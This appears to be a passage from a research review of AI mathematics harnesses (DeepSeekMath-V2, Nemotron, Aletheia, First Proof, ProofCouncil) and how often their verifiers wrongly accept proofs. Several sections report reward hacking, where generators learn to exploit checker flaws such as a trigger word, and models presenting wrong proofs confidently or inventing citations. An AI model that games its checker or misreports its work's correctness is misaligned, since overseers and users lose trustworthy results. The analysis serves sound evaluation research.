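R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), with R_Z = R_score × R_meta.

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment: R_score measures how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the flaws that the generator reports. These are the rewards in some typical cases, assuming a correct format and a full R_meta:

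| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that writes a bad proof always receives a higher reward for admitting the flaws than for hiding them, provided that the verifier has detected them. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a generator that reports the flaw and gives itself 0 receives a reward of 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect receives 1. The formula therefore rewards agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right.

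The generator also starts each round of training from the verifier's weights, and the finished model both writes and checks proofs. The final checks are therefore still done by fresh instances of the model that wrote the proof, although training has made that model better at checking.

### Labels from repeated checks

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and people needed longer to grade its proofs. DeepSeek automated the grading in three steps:

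1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes m assessments, and the analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label. If no objection survives, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are dropped.

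If one analysis finds a subtle flaw one time in five, sixteen independent analyses will all miss it with probability about 0.03. Repeated checking can therefore teach the verifier to find in one reading a flaw that it used to find only sometimes. But if none of the analyses can find the flaw, the proof receives the label 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. People provided the original scores and the meta-verifier's training data. Shao and colleagues do not say how many proofs those people graded, so the overall share of grading that was automated is unknown. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

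Yang, Wang and colleagues at Peking University (2026) did measure this agreement in *ProofVerifier*. They had three models judge each proof, five times in total, and kept only unanimous verdicts. People then audited samples from 30 batches, each with its own source of problems, prompting method and generator. Twelve batches failed the audit, even though the models had agreed on every proof in them. In the 18 that passed, the labels matched human judgements 94.3 percent of the time. The audits took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for grading every proof by hand. Training on these labels raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter verifier from 72.5 to 82.4 percent.

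### Refinement on IMO Shortlist problems

DeepSeek tested the trained loop on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO Shortlist, from which the organisers choose the contest problems. A single response was limited to 128,000 tokens, which was often too few for the model to repair every flaw it had found in its own proof. Shao and colleagues ran 32 threads per problem. In each thread, the model wrote a proof and a self-assessment, then received both in a new prompt and wrote an improved version. The thread stopped when the model gave itself a perfect score or reached the limit on attempts, which the researchers varied from one to eight. They judged each final proof by majority vote over 32 analyses from their own final verifier.

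The average score rose substantially as the limit increased. The proofs that the model itself rated highest for each problem scored well above the average. Untrained models had often made their answers worse when they tried to correct them, so this is some evidence that models can learn self-correction.

However, the verifier that had supplied the training reward also judged the proofs. The experiment shows that the model's revisions raise the verifier's score and the model's self-assessments predict that score. It does not test whether the proofs became correct at the same rate as the score rose, because a proof with a flaw that the verifier regularly misses is rated correct in most of the 32 analyses.

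In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, later work at NVIDIA, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) regraded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for the 30 Advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, using another DeepSeek model as the judge. The judge's average over 64 gradings was 73.8 percent, compared with 61.9 percent from human experts. Changing a proof's score to 0 whenever any of its 64 gradings was 0 lowered the judge's score to 57.7 percent.

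### Sixty-four checks

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used a larger search. It began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round, it selected the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight analyses, preferring those that reported flaws. It used each pair to generate one new proof, for a total of 512 per round. If each new proof also received 64 analyses, a round required 32,768 analyses. The search ended after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 analyses.

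Experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each contest problem. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, as Huang and Yang's pipeline had done without special training. It solved four of the six problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems and made minor errors on the last. It scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

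These human grades are better evidence about the checker than the Shortlist experiment. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own work. Shao and colleagues don't report how often a wrong proof passes all 64 checks, which someone with an open problem would also need to know.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) helps interpret that number. It models each wrong proof as having its own probability α of passing a check, so the proof passes k checks with probability αᵏ. With k = 64, a proof with α = 0.2 has practically no chance of passing them all, one with α = 0.95 passes with probability 0.04, and one with α = 0.99 passes with probability 0.53. A wrong proof with α = 1 passes no matter how many checks are run.

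Suppose that correct proofs always pass and that the verifier rejects all wrong proofs except 2 percent, whose flaws it never detects. If one proof in five is correct, a proof that passes 64 checks is correct with probability 0.93. If only one in 50 is correct, as may happen with open problems, the probability is 0.51.

### When the checker errs during training

When a checker accepts a wrong proof in an ordinary self-checking loop, the result is one wrong answer. During training, the model is also rewarded for that proof, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors in reinforcement learning and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

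Random errors by the checker mostly slow learning. With the earlier pass rates of t for right answers and f for wrong ones, a right answer earns t − f more reward on average than a wrong one. If t is 0.9 and f is 0.2, the difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. Training still favors right answers, though the model's final performance may be lower. False rejections withhold reward from good work, which also tends to slow learning or lower final performance.

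False acceptances are more dangerous when the generator can produce them repeatedly. If a phrase or style of argument leads the checker to accept wrong answers, training makes it more common, even if it was rare at first. In one experiment, a model trained with a checker that wrongly passed answers containing the word "python" scored 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a sound checker. In a proof, the trigger might be a confident reference to a standard theorem that does not apply.

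The error rates also change as the generator improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generators with 15 verifiers and found that wrong answers from strong generators were harder to catch, because the rest of the argument stayed consistent with an early mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where the share of wrong answers a verifier rejected fell from 68 to 17 percent. DeepSeek addresses this problem by retraining the verifier on new proofs, although the new labels come from the verifier itself.

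In one experiment in the survey, using a reliable checker at every tenth training step meant that progress was delayed rather than permanently stalled, but preventing a complete collapse required using one at every second step. Nearly all the training studies used models from the Qwen family, few of them as large as DeepSeek's, and many compared final answers with a reference. The studies identify the risk for proof training but do not measure it.

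Accurate human labels don't remove the risk either, because a checker can learn to predict them from superficial features. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) tested a rule that rejected any proof about a triangle and otherwise accepted those containing three hyphens in a row. The rule agreed with human graders on 65 percent of a public test set, more often than GPT-4.1 did. Models often fail at geometry, and the generators that wrote the most correct proofs used hyphens to separate sections.

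The same researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge proofs. On a separate set of contest proofs, the share of the proofs it passed that were correct rose from 23 to 54 percent. On problems with a known final answer, that share rose only from 60 to 63 percent. The researchers suspect the model learned to notice missing justifications and poor style more than false mathematics.

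### How much comes from training and how much from the loop

Open successors to DeepSeekMath-V2 make it possible to separate the effect of training from the effect of the loop. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model, first on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then by reinforcement learning against marking schemes. Training raised its score on IMO-ProofBench from 20.4 to 40.0 percent. Running the trained model in DeepSeek's loop raised the score to 54.0 percent, using 17 times as many tokens. Gemini 3 Pro graded these proofs, and a person who reviewed a sample agreed with its grades on most problems. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, a 30-billion-parameter model, gained a similar amount from the loop. Its score on the benchmark's Advanced problems rose from 40.7 percent after the first round to 53.4 percent after the fifth.

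A larger NVIDIA project compared specialised and general models over eight rounds. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general reasoning model with 550 billion parameters. They trained one version to imitate proofs, revisions and checks written by a DeepSeek model. They trained another by reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's reward for proofs, leaving out the part for self-assessment. Each version then wrote, checked and revised its own proofs of 30 problems, and a fourth run combined all three. A jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic awarded these points out of 210:

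| Stage | General model | Trained by imitation | Trained by reinforcement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, accepted proofs only | 34 | 70 | 47 | 91 |
| Round 4, accepted proofs only | 114 | 126 | 137 | 167 |
| Round 8, accepted proofs only | 145 | 147 | 152 | 167 |
| Round 8, with the best unaccepted proofs | 162 | 165 | 180 | 188 |

Imitation training doubled the score after one round, but the general model had almost caught up by the eighth, so this training mostly reduced the number of rounds needed. Reinforcement learning kept an 18-point lead when unaccepted proofs were counted. Because the general model could already reason about mathematics, the comparison covers only the last stage of training.

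Training also produced versions that failed on different problems. Counting the top-ranked proof for every problem, the reinforcement-trained version scored 135 with 128 first-round attempts per problem and 139 with 256. Adding 64 attempts by the imitation-trained version instead of the extra 128 used about the same number of tokens and raised the score from 135 to 159.

A model trained on transcripts of a loop may still need the loop. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) used a harness that combines several attempts at a contest problem into one answer, and scored 43.6 percent with 85 calls to a small model. A copy of the model trained on the harness's transcripts levelled off near 36 percent when it answered in a single pass, while a model more than twice the size closed the gap. They also prove, assuming a standard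 conjecture in complexity theory, that a fixed-depth network with a short chain of reasoning cannot perform some searches that a harness can build from the network's individual steps.

For checking, the specialised Nemotron versions were much stricter than the general one. Moshkov and colleagues tested them on 300 proofs, many of them difficult to judge, and treated the outside jury's verdict as correct. Every check had to approve:

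| Checkers | Wrong proofs passed | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 checks | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained by reinforcement, 8 checks | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Trained by imitation, 8 checks | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, 16 checks | 1.1% | 81.3% |

On these figures, a pass from the general model multiplies the odds that a proof is right by about 2.4, and a pass from both trained versions by about 17. The second number is uncertain because it is based on only two wrong proofs that passed. The project accepted a high rate of false rejections because a false rejection only delays the search. Relaxing the rule to 14 approvals out of 16 raised the share of wrong proofs that passed to 17 percent.

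One of the two wrong proofs had a minor formal gap. The other gave an optimum that a counterexample refutes, and the jury scored it 0 out of 7. The three versions of Nemotron had each checked that proof eight times and approved it every time.

The combined system officially entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It received full marks on four problems and one point each for its best proofs on Problems 3 and 6, where the search was still running when time ran out. The system's own checkers had estimated a total of about 32. The outside jury, which graded the proofs after the contest, reached about the same total and also gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6.

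## Aletheia: Google DeepMind's generator, verifier and reviser

Open problems lack the known proofs that olympiad graders work from, so mathematicians have to read the proofs that a harness's checker approved to learn how often the checker is right. Google DeepMind arranged such a review twice for its mathematics agent, Aletheia. The agent is built on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several ideas in parallel before it answers. Aletheia attempted 700 open Erdős problems in December 2025 and ten research questions, whose answers were still secret, in February 2026.

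### Three subagents

Aletheia has a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser, each of which makes several calls to a Gemini model. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain that they separated the finished text from the reasoning that produced it, so the Verifier works much like a fresh instance. Aletheia writes ordinary mathematical prose, whereas Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works in a formal language.

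*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) shows the Verifier's three possible verdicts in a flowchart. A solution judged correct becomes the final output. A solution that needs minor fixes goes to the Reviser and then back to the Verifier. If the solution has a critical flaw, the Generator starts again. If the Verifier approves no solution within a preset number of attempts, Aletheia returns none.

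| Step | Manual loop | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|
| Write a proof | The author conversation answers the person's prompt | The Generator writes a candidate solution |
| Check it | The person pastes the statement and proof into a new conversation | The Verifier reads the candidate without the Generator's reasoning |
| Judge the objections | The person decides which are sound | No person is involved; the Verifier's verdict determines the next step |
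| Repair small faults | The person returns the objections to the author conversation | The Reviser edits the candidate |
| Respond to a fatal flaw | The person usually asks the same conversation for a correction | The Generator starts again |
| Stop | The checker finds no errors, or the person gives up | The Verifier approves, or the attempts reach the limit |

After a failed check, Huang and Yang's pipeline always revises the proof, whereas Aletheia's Verifier chooses between a repair and a restart. Restarting should help the model leave a cognitive well, but only if the Verifier identifies the flaw as critical.

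Aletheia can also search the web, open pages and run Python. Without search, the model often invented sources. In a proof about a knot, it cited a theorem from a nonexistent paper. Internet access alone did not fix this, but after extensive training with the tools, the model invented far fewer titles and authors. Its remaining citation errors were subtler. In an answer about the divisors of whole numbers, it attributed a "classical result" to a real 1976 paper that does not contain it. A checker that only confirms a cited paper exists would miss this error. Python reduced calculation errors only slightly, which Feng and colleagues attribute to Gemini already being good at calculation.

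### Evidence for a separate verifier

The design was based on the observation that the model could recognise flaws in its finished text that it had overlooked while writing it. Feng and his co-authors suggest two explanations. Training may encourage a model to guess or bluff when it has to produce an answer. Alternatively, the long reasoning before an answer may make a wrong solution seem more probable than it is. The second explanation resembles Song's argument for fresh sessions. The experiments do not test which explanation is right.

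Working without internet access, Aletheia scored 95.1 percent on the 30 Advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, as graded by human experts. The previous best was 65.7 percent, from the version of Deep Think that reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Most of the improvement came from the underlying model. By January 2026, Deep Think could match its earlier scores with about a hundredth of the computation, and it scored roughly 90 percent by itself with the most computation tested. The harness therefore added about five points, while using less computation than that.

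The harness helped slightly more on FutureMath Basic, Google DeepMind's internal set of PhD-level exercises. In Luong and Mirrokni's graph, Aletheia scores about 46 percent and Deep Think at most about 38. Deep Think had no tools in these tests, so if Aletheia could search the web, some of the difference may come from searching rather than checking.

Aletheia could also decline to answer, which made the answers it did give more reliable. It answered 29 of the 30 olympiad problems, and those answers earned 98.3 percent of the available marks. It answered fewer than 60 percent of the PhD-level exercises, and just over 82 percent of those answers were right. Approved answers were less likely to be right on the harder exercises, as the formula for passed proofs predicts when fewer proofs are right before checking.

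### The audit of 700 Erdős problems

For Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, the starting point was every problem that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia worked on them from 2 to 9 December 2025. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed down the approved answers. Specialists then examined the remaining ones and consulted outside experts when they were unsure whether a correct result was new. The numbers fell as follows:

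| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Answers approved by Aletheia's Verifier | 212 | 30.3% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 94.3% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 20.6% |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 4 | 30.8% |

The Verifier had approved all 200 gradable answers, but 137 (68.5 percent) were fundamentally wrong. Of the 63 that were technically correct, 50 (79 percent) answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. If an answer had to address the intended problem, 187 of the 200 approvals (93.5 percent) were false acceptances.

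These percentages do not measure how often the Verifier passes a wrong proof, because nobody graded the drafts it rejected. We can make a rough estimate for complete runs if we assume that Aletheia never had a correct proof for any of the 488 problems it left unanswered. Excluding the 12 problems with ambiguous answers, it then failed to find a correct proof for 625 problems and returned a wrong one for 137 of them, or 22 percent. The rate for a single check could be much lower, since a run can include many checks. The 22 percent rate was still enough for wrong answers to outnumber right ones by more than two to one, because Aletheia found correct proofs for so few of the problems.

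The 68.5 percent figure may be slightly too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the first readers' judgements may have been less reliable because they had to work quickly, so the readers may have discarded some correct answers. Aletheia also used a weaker model than the one in the January 2026 benchmark tests.

The 50 answers to unintended questions resemble the single-vertex counterexamples from the OpenConjecture project. When a statement was ambiguous, the model tended to answer the easiest interpretation, even if an expert would have seen that Erdős did not mean it.

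Of the 13 answers to the intended question, five identified a solution already in the literature. One of these was for Problem 333, which Barreto, a co-author of the audit, had believed to be open. In four other cases, Aletheia produced a correct solution, but people later found an earlier one. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, and a 1981 paper had answered Problem 1089 in a passing remark. The remaining four seemed new, although the audit had counted five. Experts thought none of these four was substantial enough for a research paper by itself, but a collaboration with mathematicians extended the solution to Problem 1051 into one.

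Feng and his co-authors also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without crediting it. They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs that it had copied the rediscovered solutions, but what the model learned in training may not appear in the logs.

The 13 problems that Aletheia solved also provided a test of the harness. Deep Think, with the same base model and about twice the computation per problem, solved eight of them. This comparison favours Aletheia because it leaves out any problems that only Deep Think might have solved. Web search could also have helped with the five literature finds.

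A second comparison gave Deep Think the prompts behind several research papers to which Aletheia had contributed, with a similar amount of total computation. Deep Think reproduced some of the results but failed on all three prompts for a paper whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia. These prompts were also chosen because Aletheia had succeeded on them. Feng and colleagues write that in their wider tests, the AI made no progress on most research-level problems without human help.

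### First Proof

The second audit used the ten questions in *First Proof*, by Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026). These mathematicians had come across the questions in their own research, and they withheld the solutions until the end of 13 February 2026. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of the agent. Aletheia A used the February base model of Gemini 3 Deep Think, and Aletheia B used the January model. Feng, Jung and colleagues pasted in each question unchanged, did not interact with the agents afterwards, and emailed the answers to the First Proof team 52 minutes before the deadline.

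Each answer Aletheia returned went through one more prompt, the "verification and extraction prompt", before any expert read it. This prompt gave Gemini 3 Deep Think the question and the candidate solution and told it to act as a peer reviewer for a leading journal. The model had to analyse the question independently, check the solution line by line and choose one of three verdicts. "Correct" meant that the solution was flawless. "Wrong" meant that it could not be saved without replacing its main approach. If the verdict was "fixable", the model had to write out a complete corrected version. The prompt also required the proof in LaTeX, the typesetting format mathematicians use, so that nobody would have to reformat it.

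Both versions answered the same six questions. The table shows the extra prompt's verdict on each proof, followed by the experts' judgement of the final text:

| Problem | A: extra prompt | A: experts | B: extra prompt | B: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | No answer | | Wrong | Not submitted |
| 5 | Fixable | Correct | Correct | Misread the question |
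| 7 | Fixable | Critically flawed | Correct | Correct |
| 8 | Correct | Inadequate | Correct | Correct, by 5 of 7 |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Google DeepMind counts six problems as solved and four as declined. On the declined problems, the agents either reported finding no solution or ran out of time. The one exception was Aletheia B's proof for Problem 3, which the extra prompt filtered out.

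The total of six solved problems is a best-of-two result, which counts a problem if either version solved it. Aletheia A solved four and Aletheia B solved five. A user without expert help would have received two approved proofs for Problem 7, one right and one wrong, and could not have told which was right.

Aletheia's Verifier had approved 13 proofs, including one for Problem 3 that nobody reports having graded. If that proof was wrong and the majority was right about Problem 8, nine of the 13 (69 percent) were correct in their final form, more than twice the share in the Erdős audit. Feng and colleagues had improved the harness and the models, but the questions were also different. Every First Proof question had a known solution, whereas many of the Erdős problems may have been beyond the model. If the odds of a proof being right before checking were about five times higher on First Proof,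 about 69 percent of the proofs the December Verifier approved there would also have been correct.

Before the deadline, all three experts consulted judged Aletheia A's proof for Problem 8 correct after a quick reading, but a closer reading revealed gaps in important places. The team first guessed that Aletheia B's proof for Problem 7 was wrong, because such complex solutions usually were, but later found it correct. None of the seven experts who read Aletheia B's proof for Problem 8 reported an error, but two considered it incomplete because it gave too little detail when extending a construction from the corners of a surface to its edges. The experts largely agreed about the mathematics but differed in how they interpreted the team's definition of "correct" as publishable after minor revisions.

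Problem 7 required about ten times as much computation as any problem the team had previously recorded. The Generator took longer to write a candidate, and the candidates needed more rounds to pass the Verifier. Even so, one of the two approved proofs was wrong.

### Was the extra prompt a hidden round?

*DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, a newsletter post possibly written by a chatbot, argues that the extra prompt was "automated multi-turn self-correction" presented as a formatting tool. It says this broke a one-shot rule, and that choosing the better of two answers let human experts filter the results.

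The prompt added a round of checking and revision. Google DeepMind disclosed it in the report, which calls it a verification prompt, includes it in a summary of all human and AI steps, and prints its full text and verdicts. The First Proof rules quoted there prohibit human mathematical input but do not require a single prompt. Feng and colleagues argue that the process was autonomous in the strictest sense because they had fixed the prompt in advance and nobody intervened while the system produced its answers. They would even consider allowing a human to ask for clarification, if the request contained no mathematical ideas and the full transcript was public.

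The extra round could have affected at most one of the six solved problems. It changed two proofs, both by Aletheia A. The rewritten proof for Problem 7 was still wrong, and that problem counts as solved because of Aletheia B's unchanged proof. For Problem 5, the rewritten proof was the only correct answer, since Aletheia B had misread the question. The extra round therefore changed the total only if Aletheia A's original proof for Problem 5 was inadequate.

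The objection about human selection is stronger. Feng and his co-authors acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose a preferred answer for each problem, and that selecting among many attempts could give a huge advantage unrelated to the AI's ability. They limited this advantage by running only two versions, and they list each version's results separately in a table, so readers can remove it.

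The extra round added little protection against wrong proofs. It rejected one of the four proofs counted as wrong, failed to repair a second and rated the other two flawless. It left eight of the nine correct proofs unchanged and rewrote the ninth.

### A flaw that other models missed

Aletheia A's proof for Problem 7 relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape. For a solid such as a cube, it is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. Suppose a symmetry swaps the points of a shape in pairs and leaves none in place. Joining each pair into one point produces a new shape. If the original shape is finite in a suitable sense, its Euler characteristic is twice that of the new one, and therefore even.

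The proof used this rule without showing that the finiteness condition held. The rule can fail without it. For example, an infinite-dimensional sphere has Euler characteristic 1, which is odd, even though sending each point to its opposite swaps all its points in pairs. (This sphere is not one of the shapes in Problem 7.) Idrissi worries about this kind of misapplied theorem.

Models from another developer also accepted the proof. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) collected 21 AI-written proofs for First Proof questions, 11 right and ten wrong. Three simple checkers used OpenAI's models. One judged the whole proof at once, one read it sentence by sentence under strict instructions, and one received the sentences separately. All three repeatedly passed Aletheia A's proof, and it was the only wrong proof that the third checker passed.

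Sun also built a checker that writes out the missing details of every step and lists the outside results the step needs. A step passes only if the checker can prove or precisely cite each result and confirm that it applies. The checker rejected all ten wrong proofs, but it also rejected three correct ones. On Problem 7, it rejected both Aletheia A's wrong proof and Aletheia B's correct one.

The checker's objection to the correct proof was about an assumption specialists take for granted, that the group of symmetries in the question can be written as matrices. It accepted the proof after Sun supplied a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. Someone working on an open conjecture can instead list the field's usual assumptions in the checker's prompt.

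Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on all 21 proofs when the prompt simply asked it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects the model had seen First Proof material in training, since the solutions and expert discussions were public by then. Finding out whether the prompt's wording helped would require a test on newly written proofs.

### Research with people in the loop

Google DeepMind has also used Deep Think in projects where experts guide the model throughout. Luong and Mirrokni summarise one that covered 18 research problems in areas including computer science, physics and economics. The experts acted as advisers, testing ideas and refining proofs with the model over repeated cycles. The project also used "balanced prompting", the same "prove or disprove" request that opens the manual loop. *AI co-mathematician* (May 2026) is also about agents intended to speed up mathematicians'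 work.

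## First Proof: hand-run exchanges and harnesses on unpublished problems

In First Proof, a series of tests, mathematicians who have solved a research problem but not yet published the solution give the problem to AI systems. The systems cannot look up the solution, and the judges have a correct proof to compare each answer with. Because each problem is known to have a proof of a few pages, a checker's approval is stronger evidence that an answer is correct than it would be for an open conjecture.

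The organisers ran batches of ten problems in February, June and October 2026. In February they published the questions and let anyone work on them for a week, without enforcing rules or grading the answers. They ran the June and October tests themselves, so those results can be used to compare harnesses with one-shot runs.

### Confident answers in February

The mathematicians first tried the February questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, studied the mathematicians' comments on the results. On nearly all ten questions, the models produced long, neatly typeset proofs that were wrong in substance, with no indication that they had failed.

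Some of these proofs cited lemmas that do not exist. In others, the error was in a claim with no citation. Question 1 was whether two probability distributions are equivalent, meaning they give probability zero to the same events. The model assumed a related equivalence, which is false in three dimensions, and called it "a fundamental result". The rest of the argument followed correctly from that false claim. On Question 3, the model used a standard construction that the question explicitly ruled out. On Question 8, it smoothed a surface correctly near each corner but never showed that the smoothed pieces fit together.

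Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then had a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write eight proofs for three of the questions. All eight were wrong, and each relied on at least one important claim the model had not justified. To find such claims automatically, they searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asked a model whether the sentence containing the phrase made an unsupported claim that the proof needed. This caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. The other four contained no such phrase, usually because the model had applied a real result where its conditions did not hold. Momus, the Princeton harness that sends back drafts containing "it is clear", can miss errors for the same reason.

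One outside entrant combined GPT-5.2 Pro with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. GPT wrote a proof in numbered steps, named the theorems it used and marked any claim it could not prove. The entrant kept telling it to continue with whatever remained open, and passed answers back and forth between GPT and Codex. A model from a different family graded the proofs, with instructions to ignore any self-assessment in them. Later stages translated the work into Lean and back into prose to check that the statement had not changed. The entrant attempted seven of the ten problems and got three right and one partly right.

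### OpenAI's exchange between two models

OpenAI attempted all ten February problems with an unreleased model still in training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an early version solved Problems 9 and 10. OpenAI's staff judged that later versions solved at least three more, including Problem 6 and, two days later, Problem 4.

The staff did several jobs that a person does in the manual loop. They sometimes suggested that a newer version of the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. They carried text between the internal model and ChatGPT, which helped with verification, formatting and style. After experts commented on some proofs, the staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

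OpenAI posted its proofs on 14 February. Six days later, it said those for Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 had a high chance of being correct. It had at first thought its proof for Problem 2 was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. So at least one of the six proofs it had considered likely to be right was wrong. OpenAI did not report which proofs ChatGPT had checked or what ChatGPT concluded, so the exchange's false acceptance rate cannot be calculated from the submission.

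The model's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the staff. Choosing which failed strategy to retry takes mathematical judgement, even if the person adds no new mathematics. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like" for a controlled evaluation. Google DeepMind's Aletheia worked on the same questions without such guidance, though experts chose between the answers from its two versions.

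### The June test

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) say they ran the next test themselves to know exactly what prompts and human help each system received. They collected problems whose contributors had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The contributors tried the problems on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT models below the Pro version, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organisers chose.

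Each system then ran on a cloud machine controlled by the organisers. It had 24 hours to answer all ten problems and could receive no further instructions. About 30 expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and at least two referees read each answer. The editors used the referees' reports to rate each answer as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected.

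The first two ratings count as a pass. When a proof had an error or gap, referees chose between minor and major revisions by asking whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without needing to check the correction themselves. They could not rate a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions for poor writing or citations, so a pass does not mean that a journal would publish the text.

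The editorial decisions give these totals:

| System | Main model | Cost | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot run | GPT-5.5 Pro | $117 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | $3,186 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| UCLA harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | $4,799 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,014 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

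ProofCouncil, built mainly at ETH Zurich, has only nine ratings because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers stopped it from answering Problem 6. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have passed that problem, since it did at least as well as the one-shot run on every other one. This explains why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best system's score as "six or seven".

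### How much the harnesses added

The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as the one-shot run, at 41 times the cost. On Problem 8, the harness's answer needed major revisions and the editors rejected the one-shot answer; these ratings were reversed on Problem 10.

Of the nine problems it answered, ProofCouncil passed the four that the one-shot run passed (1, 2, 7 and 9) as well as Problems 3 and 5. Its proof for Problem 5, about the long-run behaviour of a randomly disturbed equation, impressed the referees because it was flawless and differed from the human solution. The harness spent most of its extra computation on problems that the one-shot run had not solved. It spent $712 on Problem 3 and $313 on Problem 5, compared with between $36 and $86 on each of the four problems that both passed.

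A lead of two problems is weak evidence, because the organisers ran each system only once and another one-shot run might have solved a different set. ProofCouncil's run also cost as much as about 27 one-shot runs of the whole batch, though someone would have to pick the right answer from those 27 candidates for each problem.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of checking and revision. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) let the generator, which they call the author, question a council of three models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) and send calculations and literature searches to a separate agent with mathematical software. The council contributed useful ideas on Problems 3 and 5, including a correct direction from Claude on Problem 3. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better ideas rather than better checking.

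Momus provides even less evidence about the loop. It used a different model from the other systems, and there was no one-shot run of that model under the same conditions. Its developers reported that a timeout or similar fault had corrupted at least four calls. Its only pass was on Problem 7, which all four systems solved by finding a counterexample. On Problems 1 and 8 it tried to prove the wrong answer, and on Problem 10 it invented a definition. Momus had done well on olympiad problems by trying to both prove and disprove doubtful lemmas, but this run cannot show whether that method works on research problems.

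### ProofCouncil's fresh critic

In ProofCouncil, an author agent keeps its work in three files: the proof, a bibliography, and notes on ideas and failed attempts. After each round, a critic reads the files and lists errors and gaps. The critic normally keeps its conversation from earlier rounds so it can see whether the author has dealt with its objections. Every three rounds, the harness replaces the critic with a new instance, because a long history may influence its judgement.

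If a critic with a history accepts the proof, a fresh instance also reviews it. This final critic receives the working notes but not the author's comments on the latest draft. The harness returns the proof as a solution only if the final critic accepts it and the author considers it ready.

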